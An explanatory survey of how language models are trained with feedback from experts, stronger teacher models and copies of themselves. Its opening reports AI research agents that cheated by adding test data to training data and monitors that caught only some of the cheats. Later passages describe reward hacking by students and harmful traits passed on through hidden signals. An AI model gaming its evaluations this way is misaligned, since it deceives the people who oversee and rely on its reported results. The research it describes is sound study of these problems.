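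Some work is too long for anyone to check properly. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026), a four-part study from Meta, assembled 169 records of AI agents doing machine-learning research that contain cheating, such as adding the test data to the training data. In 41 records the agent cheated on its own, and in the rest another model inserted the cheating afterwards. The median record has over a million characters, which would take a person about 12 hours to read at an ordinary pace. It contains 264 commands, of which typically only one is the cheat.

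Li and colleagues asked eight AI models to find the offending commands. Claude Opus 5 did best, finding 73% of them on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were real cheats. AI monitors could therefore save a human reader a lot of time but would still miss many cheats. Recognising a cheat can also take very specific knowledge. Li and colleagues describe how METR, which evaluates AI models, studied agents competing to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR needed the contest's maintainer to tell real improvements from tricks.

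### Learning criteria from expert writing

In the same Meta study, Li and colleagues also used expert judgement without hiring experts. Published papers, prize-winning novels and good encyclopedia articles already show what experts consider good writing. The researchers used these texts to work out what a judge should reward, instead of using supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to imitate them word by word.

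They first showed that ordinary AI judges often favor machine-written text over good academic writing, so training against these judges would teach a model to write more like a machine. They removed a section, such as the introduction, from a well-written academic paper, had a model write a replacement of about the same length, and asked a judge which version was better. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, both strong models, chose the machine's version between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, depending on the pairing of writer and judge. When the judge instead scored each version with a rubric generated for that section using GPT-5.6's instructions, the machine's version won every time.

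Their remedy is to search for better criteria. A set of instructions, m, tells a language model how to write a rubric for any given paper. A judge uses that rubric to score the expert's section and the machine's section. The search looks for the instructions that maximise

gap(m) = average of [score of the expert's text − score of the machine's text].

In each round, another language model is given the current instructions, the gap they produce and the cases where the machine-written text still wins. It proposes a revision, which must widen the gap through differences in real quality, not superficial signs of machine writing. The instructions have a length limit so that the model can't just keep adding criteria.

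The first search used only 52 sections from 13 papers. On papers held back from the search, the average score of the experts' sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the average score of the machine's sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The original rubrics were long checklists of a paper's contents, so a section scored higher if it summarised the whole paper. Under the improved rubrics, a section scored higher if the writer left things out and kept to the section's purpose.

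Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, by GRPO. A much larger Qwen model scored its outputs with the learned rubrics. For academic papers they repeated the cycle, searching for new rubrics that exposed the trained model's remaining faults and training on those too. GPT-5.6 did the final grading, on a scale where the expert's own text scores 10:

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
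|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of academic papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Continuations of stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

The gain for stories is less certain than the gain for papers, although it looks the largest, because the story model was tested on the same set of rubrics it trained on. For papers, Li and colleagues also tested on rubrics that the model had not yet trained on. The first round of training raised the score only on the set it used, from 8.1 to 11.0. The score on the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0, and the score on the third stayed at 8.4. After a second round, which added the second set to training, the score on the third set rose to 9.6. That rise of 1.2 points is the best estimate of real improvement, because the model never trained on the third set.

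The stories had a similar problem with sentence length. Human authors averaged 17 words per sentence and the untrained model averaged 13. After training, the model averaged 27, although its rubric score had nearly tripled. When the reward also included a simple program that measured how closely such features matched the human text, the average fell to 20 without lowering the rubric score.

In blind comparisons, human readers preferred the trained model to the untrained version 16 to 2 on papers and 19 to 1 on stories. The readers were the researchers themselves, and there were few comparisons. The comparisons were also between two versions of one model, so they do not show that the trained model writes as well as an expert, or better than Claude.

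Even a good rubric needs a judge that can apply it. Using the learned rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B scored machine-written stories and Wikipedia sections above human-written ones, while three stronger judges scored the human texts higher. Li and colleagues suspect that a similar weakness limited the Wikipedia training, where even the large Qwen judge may have graded too poorly.

The method assumes that the expert's text is better, and one result supports this. When Li and colleagues sorted human papers by writing quality, the best outscored GPT-5.6's sections by 1.39 points, the middle group by 0.95 and the weakest by 0.37. If the rubrics only detected human authorship, all three groups should have had about the same lead. But the smaller lead of the weaker papers also means that the method needs increasingly good human writing as models improve. Once a model writes better than the humans in the sample,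 maximising the gap between human and model scores would reward whatever distinguishes human writing from the model's, including the humans' faults.

### Directing a project

Most expert feedback concerns an output that already exists, but an expert can also decide what is worth making. Li and colleagues tested how much such decisions help when an AI agent creates a benchmark, a set of test problems for other AI models. Benchmarks suit this experiment because a useful one must be too hard for some models to pass, and making a hard benchmark that is also fair takes judgement.

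The agent, running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, wrote ten tasks with reference solutions and grading criteria. Two models attempted the tasks, and five AI checks assessed qualities such as correctness and feasibility. The agent then revised the benchmark up to ten times, each time starting from the hardest version that had passed every check. The checks matter because the easiest way to make a model fail is to write an impossible task. The human feedback went into the agent's instructions, and no model's parameters changed in this experiment.

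Claude Opus 5, which took no part in making the benchmarks, then attempted them. A lower score means a harder benchmark. It scored 98.0 on the benchmark that the agent made without human help. Another benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a researcher's reply answers a reviewer's criticism. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version made with one sentence of human direction, and 65.9 on the version made with a detailed specification and a selection of source material. On a third benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, it scored 90.7 with one sentence of direction and 84.4 with detailed direction.

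The first comparison is weak evidence. The score of 98.0 comes from a single autonomous run in which the agent chose its own subject, and it might have chosen a harder one in another run. Each score averages only ten tasks. If task scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 13 points. The 6-point difference on failed research ideas could then easily be due to chance, and even the 17-point difference on reviewers' criticisms would be inconclusive.

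Detailed direction had a larger effect on Nemotron, another outside model, lowering its score from 81 to 39.1 on the first of these subjects and from 75.4 to 52 on the second. Detailed direction therefore probably helped, although the experiment cannot separate the effect of the instructions from that of the source material. Another weakness is that Muse Spark 1.1 checked the quality of its own benchmarks.

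The best-controlled result comes from a run in which an agent was building a benchmark of programming faults that make a model train badly without producing an error message. Li and colleagues split the run into two branches after the fifth version, when the tasks had stopped getting harder. In one branch, a person told the agent to set longer jobs, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade repairs by how the program behaved. Nemotron scored 48.8 on the final benchmark from that branch and 83.8 on the final benchmark from the branch without advice. The advice is the most likely cause of the difference because the branches shared their subject, sources and first five versions, but this result also comes from a single run.

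Models can also learn to make better use of human direction. Li and colleagues built simulated users from records of real developers working with coding agents. A simulated user might reveal requirements gradually, change one of them or report a bug, and the model being trained earned a reward if its final program passed the original task's tests. This training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on a competitive programming benchmark, averaged over ordinary and conversational versions, from 29.9% to 43.0%. Training on the same problems without conversations raised it only to 36.9%. When an AI judge replaced the tests in preparing the training conversations, average performance across three benchmarks fell from 34.0 to 25.0. Simulated users may therefore be less useful for research plans or stories, which have no tests to check the conversations against.

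### Whether models will outgrow their experts

Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. He sells that knowledge, but part of his argument is plausible because doing a job well often depends on a particular company's systems and standards, which a model can't learn from public text however capable it becomes.

There is also evidence that an expert's usefulness on a given task can end quickly. According to rawveg, Carolina Perez Sands, who corrected a model's writing for Mercor, told a Wall Street Journal podcast in June 2026 that her corrections became unnecessary within about a week. This is one person's recollection, and she could not see what else the developer had changed. Spending on experts can still grow while the number of tasks on which any particular expert is useful shrinks. Developers gain little from paying experts to correct work that a model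 already does well, so they move the money to tasks where it still fails.

Li and colleagues expect the advantage from human direction to change as models become more powerful. Their results suggest that AI will replace humans first in grading ordinary outputs, since an AI judge can apply criteria learned from existing texts at far lower cost. Humans seem harder to replace in choosing a worthwhile problem and noticing that a project has gone wrong, but the evidence comes from a handful of runs with one agent, and stronger models were available.

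## Feedback from a stronger model

Developers pay experts to demonstrate good work and to judge the policy's attempts, and a language model that outperforms the policy can do both. In either role, researchers call the stronger model the *teacher* and the policy the *student*. A teacher that demonstrates gives the student answers to imitate or its own probability for every token, while one that judges gives only scores or preferences. Demonstrations carry far more information per answer, but training the student to match them could prevent it from ever surpassing the teacher.

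### Copying the teacher's answers

The simplest form of distillation is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, which is how DeepSeek produced small reasoning models from R1. *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster. The moves are excellent, but a novice rarely reaches the positions in which the grandmaster makes them. Similarly, a student that makes a mistake early in a long answer has to continue from text unlike anything it trained on, and its errors compound. It may also copy the teacher's confident style without matching the teacher's accuracy.

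### On-policy distillation

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answers and the teacher grades them token by token. One round goes as follows:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes its own answer, as in reinforcement learning.
2. The teacher processes the finished answer once. For each token, it calculates the probability that it would have chosen that token after the same preceding text. It writes nothing itself.
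3. The trainer compares the two models' probabilities for each token to get that token's advantage.
4. An optimizer updates the student with these advantages, as in GRPO, and the student writes new answers.

If π_S is the student, π_T the teacher, x the prompt and y_t the token at position t, the advantage is

A_t = log π_T(y_t | x, earlier tokens) − log π_S(y_t | x, earlier tokens).

Suppose the student gave a word a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 6%. The advantage is ln(0.06/0.60), or −2.3. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher gives it 80%, the advantage is +1.4. Because each word gets its own advantage, the good opening and bad ending of a response can get different advantages, unlike in GRPO.

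Averaged over the student's answers, this procedure minimises a quantity called the *reverse KL divergence*:

KL(π_S ‖ π_T) = average of Σ_t [log π_S(y_t | x, earlier tokens) − log π_T(y_t | x, earlier tokens)].

The reverse divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and positive otherwise. It averages over the student's answers, so it mainly penalises the student for writing things the teacher would not. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text instead minimises the forward divergence, which averages over the teacher's answers and penalises the student for anything the teacher writes that the student would not. If a teacher writes comic and tragic stories equally often, a student that writes only tragedies has a reverse divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, but an infinite forward divergence. When a student is too small to imitate everything, minimising the reverse divergence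 therefore tends to teach it only part of the teacher's range.

Thinking Machines illustrates this grading with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The answer is zero because the ice melts, but a small student model treated the question as arithmetic. A much larger teacher model gave low probabilities to the words that began each wrong turn in the student's reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it.

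The teacher's probabilities measure what it would write next, not whether the text is right. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that researchers must check how reliable the teacher is on the student's text. Thinking Machines calls the reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always means text that the teacher would probably write. The student can't raise this reward by adding a note to a judge that the story is a masterpiece, unless the teacher writes such notes too. But the student also learns the teacher's faults, and it is penalized for a striking image that the teacher would hardly ever use, even if the image works well in the story.

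Like reinforcement learning, the method is also limited to tokens that the student sometimes produces. If the student lacks some knowledge altogether, it must first learn it through fine-tuning on text. The trainer also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which a company selling access to its model may not reveal, though some variants work without them.

### What on-policy distillation costs

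The developers of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both started from a model fine-tuned on a teacher's text. Thinking Machines reproduces their results for AIME and for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions:

| | No further training | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
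| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| GPU hours | not reported | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results with a tenth of the computing time. When Thinking Machines tried it, an 8-billion-parameter student rose from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 in about 150 updates. The company estimated that reaching 70% through more fine-tuning on a teacher's answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, although it extrapolated that figure from smaller runs.

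In a third comparison, Thinking Machines trained a base model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 updates, where reinforcement learning had needed 70, and used 50 to 100 times less computation. Reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for strategies that work. Distillation takes less because it skips this search, and here the copy learned a strategy that the first run had already found.

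All these results come from subjects with answer keys, though these served only to measure progress. Distillation needs no grader, so a developer could use the same method for stories or research plans. It is uncertain whether the gains there would be as large.

### The stronger model as a judge

A teacher can also just pick the better of two answers written by the student. Anthropic did this for harmlessness in 2022 but didn't test whether AI labels work as well as human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), from Google, compared the two on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in conversation and giving harmless ones.

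The policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the AI labeller was the largest. The labeller saw each pair of answers in both orders, and Lee and colleagues averaged its preferences to cancel any bias towards the first. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on existing human labels, then trained a policy against each. Human raters compared the results with a baseline that had no reinforcement learning:

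| Source of feedback | Summaries preferred to baseline's | Helpful answers preferred to baseline's | Answers rated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | – | 64% |
| Human labels | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| Labels from the largest model | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| Labels from a model of the policy's size | 68% | not tested | not tested |
| Direct scores from a model of the policy's size | 74% | 66% | not tested |

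When raters compared a policy trained on AI labels with one trained on human labels, they chose the first 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers, so the two kinds of feedback worked about equally well. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

The labeller that was the same size as the policy matched human preferences only 63% of the time, against 78% for the largest model. The policy trained with its labels still did almost as well as the one trained with the largest model's labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. This fits the earlier section's condition that a proxy can be wrong about many outputs and still improve the policy. In the last row of the table, Lee and colleagues skipped the reward model and had the labeller rate each answer from 1 to 10 during training. For helpful answers, the labeller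 and the untrained policy were the same model, so the policy improved without a stronger model.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its models were weak by present standards, and its texts were short. The human labels came from ordinary annotators, so AI feedback that matches theirs may still be much worse than an expert's.

### Was the judge doing the work?

Developers of open models adopted AI feedback quickly, often with GPT-4 as the judge. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, pointed out that the usual recipe mixed the effect of AI feedback with the effect of a stronger teacher. Developers first fine-tuned their model on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it on the preferences of the much stronger GPT-4. The second stage brought large gains, often more than 10 percentage points in win rate, but it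 was also the first time the model had learned from GPT-4.

Sharma and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the same base models on answers written by GPT-4, without using preferences. These models matched or beat the models that went through both stages. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the preferences, training on the preferences added little. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

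They explain this with a simulation in which a model chooses among 100 actions. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Even with a judge that ranks every pair correctly, the student improves only a little, because it rarely tries a good action that the judge could favour. Imitating the teacher brings it to the 80th percentile. The result would reverse if the student sometimes tried actions better than the teacher's, because the judge could then reward it for surpassing the teacher.

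The criticism has limits. The student learned from a fixed collection of answer pairs, so the judge never scored the answers the student wrote during training. Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending the result to human feedback, because people find it much easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. A stronger judge also cannot explain the result Lee and colleagues got with a model that scored its own answers.

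Later work supports the central point that a model can learn a lot from a stronger model's answers, but has found better ways to use the stronger model than fine-tuning on its text. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student with a 30-billion-parameter teacher. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text raised the student's average on four mathematics competitions from 15.4% to 35.1%, and on-policy distillation raised it to 42.6%.

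AI judges are still useful when a developer wants to reward something other than resemblance to the teacher. Lambert describes how AI feedback spread from labelling preferences to scoring outputs against rubrics. Its main weakness is that it tends to repeat the same errors. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as noisy but unbiased and AI feedback as the opposite. Human feedback can be biased too, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators shared many of their errors, but more labels from the same AI judge will not remove its bias. Lee and colleagues added AI labels to human labels and saw no improvement over human labels alone. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a small set of human labels to estimate and correct the AI's bias, which outperforms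 simply mixing the two kinds of label.

### Can a student surpass its teacher?

On-policy distillation aims to make the student identical to the teacher, so any lead over the teacher would be accidental. Yang and colleagues changed the target. They compare the teacher with a *reference model*, usually the student before training, and treat the difference between the two as a direction of improvement. The student then moves further in that direction than the teacher did:

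log π_target = log π_T + (λ − 1)(log π_T − log π_ref) + constant.

With λ = 1, this is ordinary on-policy distillation. With λ above 1, the target exaggerates the teacher's differences from the reference. Suppose a proof has two possible next steps, and the reference takes the better one 20% of the time and the teacher 40%. The target takes it 46% of the time with λ = 1.25 and 52% with λ = 1.5.

Yang and colleagues made a mathematics teacher by applying reinforcement learning to the 4-billion-parameter student itself, and also tried the larger teacher described above. Their averages on the four competitions were:

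| Student | Teacher | Before | On-policy distillation | Extrapolation (λ = 1.25) | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Same model after reinforcement learning | 15.4 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 46.0 |
| 4 billion | 30 billion | 15.4 | 42.6 | 45.3 | 59.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 30 billion | 8.8 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 59.7 |

In the first row, the student surpassed its teacher by two points. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning improved the teacher by only 0.9, so the student's lead probably isn't due only to extra training. The lead is small and uneven, though, at 4.7 points on one competition and 0.4 on another. With extrapolation, one student also learned from separate mathematics and programming teachers and beat each in its own subject. But λ = 1.5 made training unstable. Yang and colleagues suspect that the teacher and reference differ greatly on some tokens for reasons unrelated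 to quality, and that the student exploited those tokens. That would be a form of the hacking that distillation was supposed to avoid.

Ordinary on-policy distillation left both students far behind the larger teacher, closing 61% of the gap for the 4-billion-parameter student and 28% for the smaller one. Surprisingly, the 4-billion-parameter student learned slightly more from a teacher of its own size that scored 46.0 than from one that scored 59.7, presumably because a teacher developed from the student reasons in ways the student can reproduce. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) focuses on when a teacher's guidance is both reliable and learnable.

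Other researchers have also worked on extrapolation. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) uses Yang and colleagues' method as a baseline. *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) builds its target from two predictions by a single teacher.

### When there is no stronger model

The developer of the world's strongest model has no stronger model to train it with. The developer can keep that model unreleased, perhaps because it costs too much to run, and use it to teach the smaller models it sells. The public then sees rapid progress even though the best model has not improved.

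Distillation can still help such a developer in narrower ways. The developer can use reinforcement learning to train several specialists from one model, then merge them into a single student by distillation. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the specialist in each prompt's subject grades the student's answer. Distilling from an earlier version of a model can also restore skills that later training has damaged. Thinking Machines fine-tuned a model on internal company documents, which raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original model as teacher then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

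*RISE* (2026) tries to construct the missing teacher. It trains a model for a while by reinforcement learning with checkable answers, measures how the parameters changed, and extends the change:

teacher = old parameters + β × (new parameters − old parameters), with β greater than 1.

The model then learns from this extrapolated version of itself by distillation. The teacher contains no outside knowledge, so the method works only if the initial training moved the model in the right direction. Answer keys make that likely in mathematics. If the reward came from a judge that favored long stories, the extrapolated teacher would presumably write even longer ones.

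Each of these methods copies, combines or extends improvements that some other signal produced. For the most capable models, that signal has to come from experts, automatic checks, models of equal ability or weaker judges.

### Traits that the teacher passes on unasked

A student can pick up more from a teacher than the developer intended. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any other text from its output and fine-tuned a student on the numbers. The student then chose owls more often when asked for its favourite animal. They named this *subliminal learning*, and found that a teacher could also pass on broadly harmful behaviour through numbers.

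The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student started from the same model. Cloud and colleagues propose that imitating any of the teacher's outputs moves such a student's parameters towards the teacher's, so the student also acquires the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that subliminal learning matters much in practice. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the transfer depended on the size of the add-on and on the standing instructions given to the student, and it vanished when they trained the whole model. A student trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training and 13% without them, compared with 9% for the untrained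 model.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) found the effect under full fine-tuning after all. It also crossed between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and architectures, though usually much more weakly. Tang and colleagues then tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes all the text. The students continued ordinary passages, and a filter removed any that mentioned the animal in question. In 26 of 30 pairings of different models, the student still acquired the teacher's preference for bears, partly because the teacher gives bear-related words a higher probability even where they don't appear in the text. When the researchers excluded animal names from the calculation, the transfer fell sharply, but it did not disappear between copies of the same model.

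Most of these models had 160 million parameters, and the traits were simple preferences. Nief and colleagues studied larger models that already followed instructions, which may account for the disagreement. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more worrying trait in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Teachers trained to give harmful responses on subjects such as medicine and finance graded students' answers to harmless prompts. The students became harmful too, and more so than students fine-tuned on text the teacher had written. The study used LoRA, and each student started from the same model as its teacher, so the result may not hold for other kinds of training.

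If it does hold, inspecting the training text is a poor safeguard for on-policy distillation, because the student wrote that text and the harm comes from the teacher's probabilities. Developers would have to examine the teacher. The teacher's probabilities can also pass on good behaviour, since a well-behaved teacher restored it in students that had lost it.

### A judge's favour towards its own students

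A judge may also score a student model too highly because the student's training data came from that judge or a related model, a bias called *preference leakage*. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The three models then judged the students against one another.

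To measure leakage, they compared two judges' verdicts on the same student. If GPT-4o picks its own student as the winner in 60% of contests and Gemini picks that student in 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score is the average of this excess across the two judges, each rating its own student. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 24% with one type of student and 28% with another. For Llama and Gemini it was 16% and 22%, and for GPT-4o and Llama it was about zero.

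The measure detects only differences between two judges, so a score near zero does not prove that they are fair. GPT-4o and Llama may share tastes that lead both to overrate both students. Leakage was worse for smaller students, which may learn the teacher's format and phrasing more readily than its substance. It also grew with the share of training data that came from the judge. It was strongest on subjective questions, so it probably affects stories more than mathematics.

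Preference leakage also complicates the argument about AI feedback. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to evaluate models that had learned from GPT-4's answers. They thought this favoured the models trained on GPT-4's preferences, since GPT-4 was the judge in both training and testing. But GPT-4 may also have overrated the models that had learned to write like it, which would exaggerate the advantage of fine-tuning on its text.

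## Feedback from the same model or an equal one

The developer of the strongest model cannot get feedback from a better one, but it can use a second copy of the same model as a judge. This seems circular because both copies have the same parameters. If the judge can detect that a research plan has a worthless control group, the copy that wrote the plan should have been able to avoid the mistake.

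A model can still improve from feedback given by a copy of itself, because the two work under different conditions. The policy, which is the model being trained, chooses each token before the rest of the answer exists. The copy acting as judge sees the finished answer, and can reason about it at length or grade it several times. This advantage shrinks if the policy already drafts, checks and revises before it answers, because it has then done much of the judging itself. The judge also has an advantage on tasks where recognising a good answer takes less skill than producing one, such as sudoku.

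A developer can also give the judge a written principle or a fact that the writer lacked. The principle might be that a plan must state which result would count against its hypothesis, and the fact might be a reference answer or the output of a test. Both add knowledge from outside the model, which extra computation and a change of role cannot do.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's Constitutional AI relies mainly on written principles. Bai and colleagues began with a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless. When asked how to break into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. They then asked the model to critique its answer by listing the ways it was harmful or illegal, and to rewrite it without the harmful content. The model did four rounds of critique and revision for each prompt, each using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16.

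Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 provocative prompts. People had written 42,496 of them, and a model had written the rest. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the prompts and the revised answers, leaving out the critiques. The new model therefore learned to give, on its first attempt, the kind of answer that the original had reached only by criticising and rewriting its own work.

The second stage was reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A feedback model compared two answers according to a principle, and the probability it gave to each answer became the label for training the reward model. Letting the feedback model reason first made the larger models more accurate on a set of 438 test comparisons. It also pushed the labels close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning usually ended by stating which answer was better. Policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers.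 Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting every such label to between 40% and 60%. This kept the direction of each judgement but removed most of its strength. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 99% corresponds to a difference of 4.6 points between the reward model's scores for the two answers, while a label of 60% corresponds to a difference of only 0.4.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favored the resulting model, because Anthropic had collected the human labels under earlier instructions that ended up rewarding evasive answers, but told the workers in the final comparison to prefer answers that engaged with the question. A clearer advantage is that when developers change their minds about what the model should do, they can rewrite a principle instead of collecting new labels.

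The critiques may have mattered little. When Bai and colleagues had the model revise its answer without writing a critique first, small models did worse, but large ones did about as well. Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were still mostly less harmful. Much of the benefit probably came from a second attempt guided by a principle, whether or not the critique was right. The method is also well suited to reducing harm, because a model trained on a wide range of text can already recognise most harmful advice. A principle cannot help a model find a flaw in a research plan if the model lacks the knowledge to recognise it.

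Training for too long also made the policy harsh with users, or led it to add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

### A model that grades itself and repeats

In Constitutional AI, the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to make the judge improve along with the policy by using a single model for both. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they had a model score answers that people had already ranked, with a short justification, and kept the gradings that matched the human order. Each round of self-training then went as follows:

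1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts that resemble the human-written ones.
2. The policy writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The policy grades each answer three times on a five-point scale, and the trainer averages the grades.
4. The trainer pairs the best answer with the worst, and drops the prompt if all four have the same score.
5. The policy trains on the pairs by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without a separate reward model.

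The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. GPT-4 graded the outputs:

| | Before self-training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Writing, humanities and similar tasks (out of 10) | 8.6 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
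| Average length of an answer | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and saw the same steady improvement. But the answers more than doubled in length, and both people and AI judges tend to rate longer answers more highly, so some of the gain may be due to length alone.

Most of the judge's improvement came from the grading examples, which depended on human rankings. When Yuan and colleagues added them, the judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training then added 3 points. The grading instructions had a larger effect. The same model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs when the scale awarded one point for each of five qualities, but on 26.6% when it described five overall levels of quality. Guessing would give 50%, so the judge presumably gave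 many pairs equal scores on the second scale.

Self-training did little for reasoning, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and that their prompts contained too little reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution separately. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the loop, but its reward is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, so it is a theory of sharpening and does not explain what a judge gains by reasoning about an answer before scoring it.

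### Anchoring the judge in checkable tasks

If one model both writes and judges, its standards can drift with nothing to correct them. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to prevent this when it trained Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), K2 answered automatically checkable mathematics and coding problems as well as open-ended requests that no program could check. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website gives writing a research report as an example of an open-ended request.

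K2 wrote several answers to each open-ended request, then acted as a critic and compared them in pairs. Moonshot had first fine-tuned the critic on collections of preferences. The critic judged answers using rubrics, some of which described the general values Moonshot wanted in an assistant, while others targeted known tricks for earning reward. Moonshot's staff also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of request. The critic could weigh most rubrics against its own judgement, except any that Moonshot made mandatory.

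Moonshot kept training the critic as the policy changed, using the policy's latest attempts at checkable problems. If the critic favoured a program that failed its tests, for instance, the test results could be used to correct it. Moonshot hoped that better judgement of code and mathematics would carry over to stories and advice. Some of it plausibly does, since noticing a contradiction or an ignored instruction is useful there too. Training on unit tests seems much less likely to help a critic judge which of two endings is more moving.

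Moonshot also limited the ways K2 could get higher ratings from its critic without giving better answers. It set a maximum length for each type of task and penalised longer answers, which would have curbed the growth in length that Yuan and colleagues saw. It also checked for answers containing false claims that an instruction had been followed.

K2 did well at open-ended work. On a creative writing benchmark, its win rate was 85.0%, compared with 72.8% for the best of the six rival models in Moonshot's comparison. It also ranked fifth on a public leaderboard based on more than 3,000 user votes. These results are for the finished model, so we can't tell from them how much the self-critique contributed compared with everything else Moonshot did. The report dates from July 2025, and later models may use a different arrangement.

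### When agreement becomes the reward

Some methods reward a model for giving consistent answers, without using a judge. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the trainer samples several solutions to a problem, treats the most common final answer as correct, and rewards every solution that reached it.

This can work because the majority answer is often more accurate than a single sample. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, and the policy picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority answer from nine samples is then right 73% of the time. But if the policy is right only 40% of the time, the majority answer is right 27% of the time, and most of the reward goes to the wrong answer.

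*Co-RL* (2026) works out where this leads. If p is the probability of the right answer, training changes it at the rate

dp/dt = η p(1 − p) G(p),

where η sets the speed of learning and G(p) is the average push from the majority vote. With three samples per problem, G(p) comes to √2 × p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. A policy that starts at 51% therefore moves towards 100%, and one that starts at 49% moves towards zero. When wrong answers vary, the right one can win with much less than half the votes, as long as no single wrong answer is more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves the general result: the probability of whichever answer the policy favours at the start converges to 1, right or wrong.

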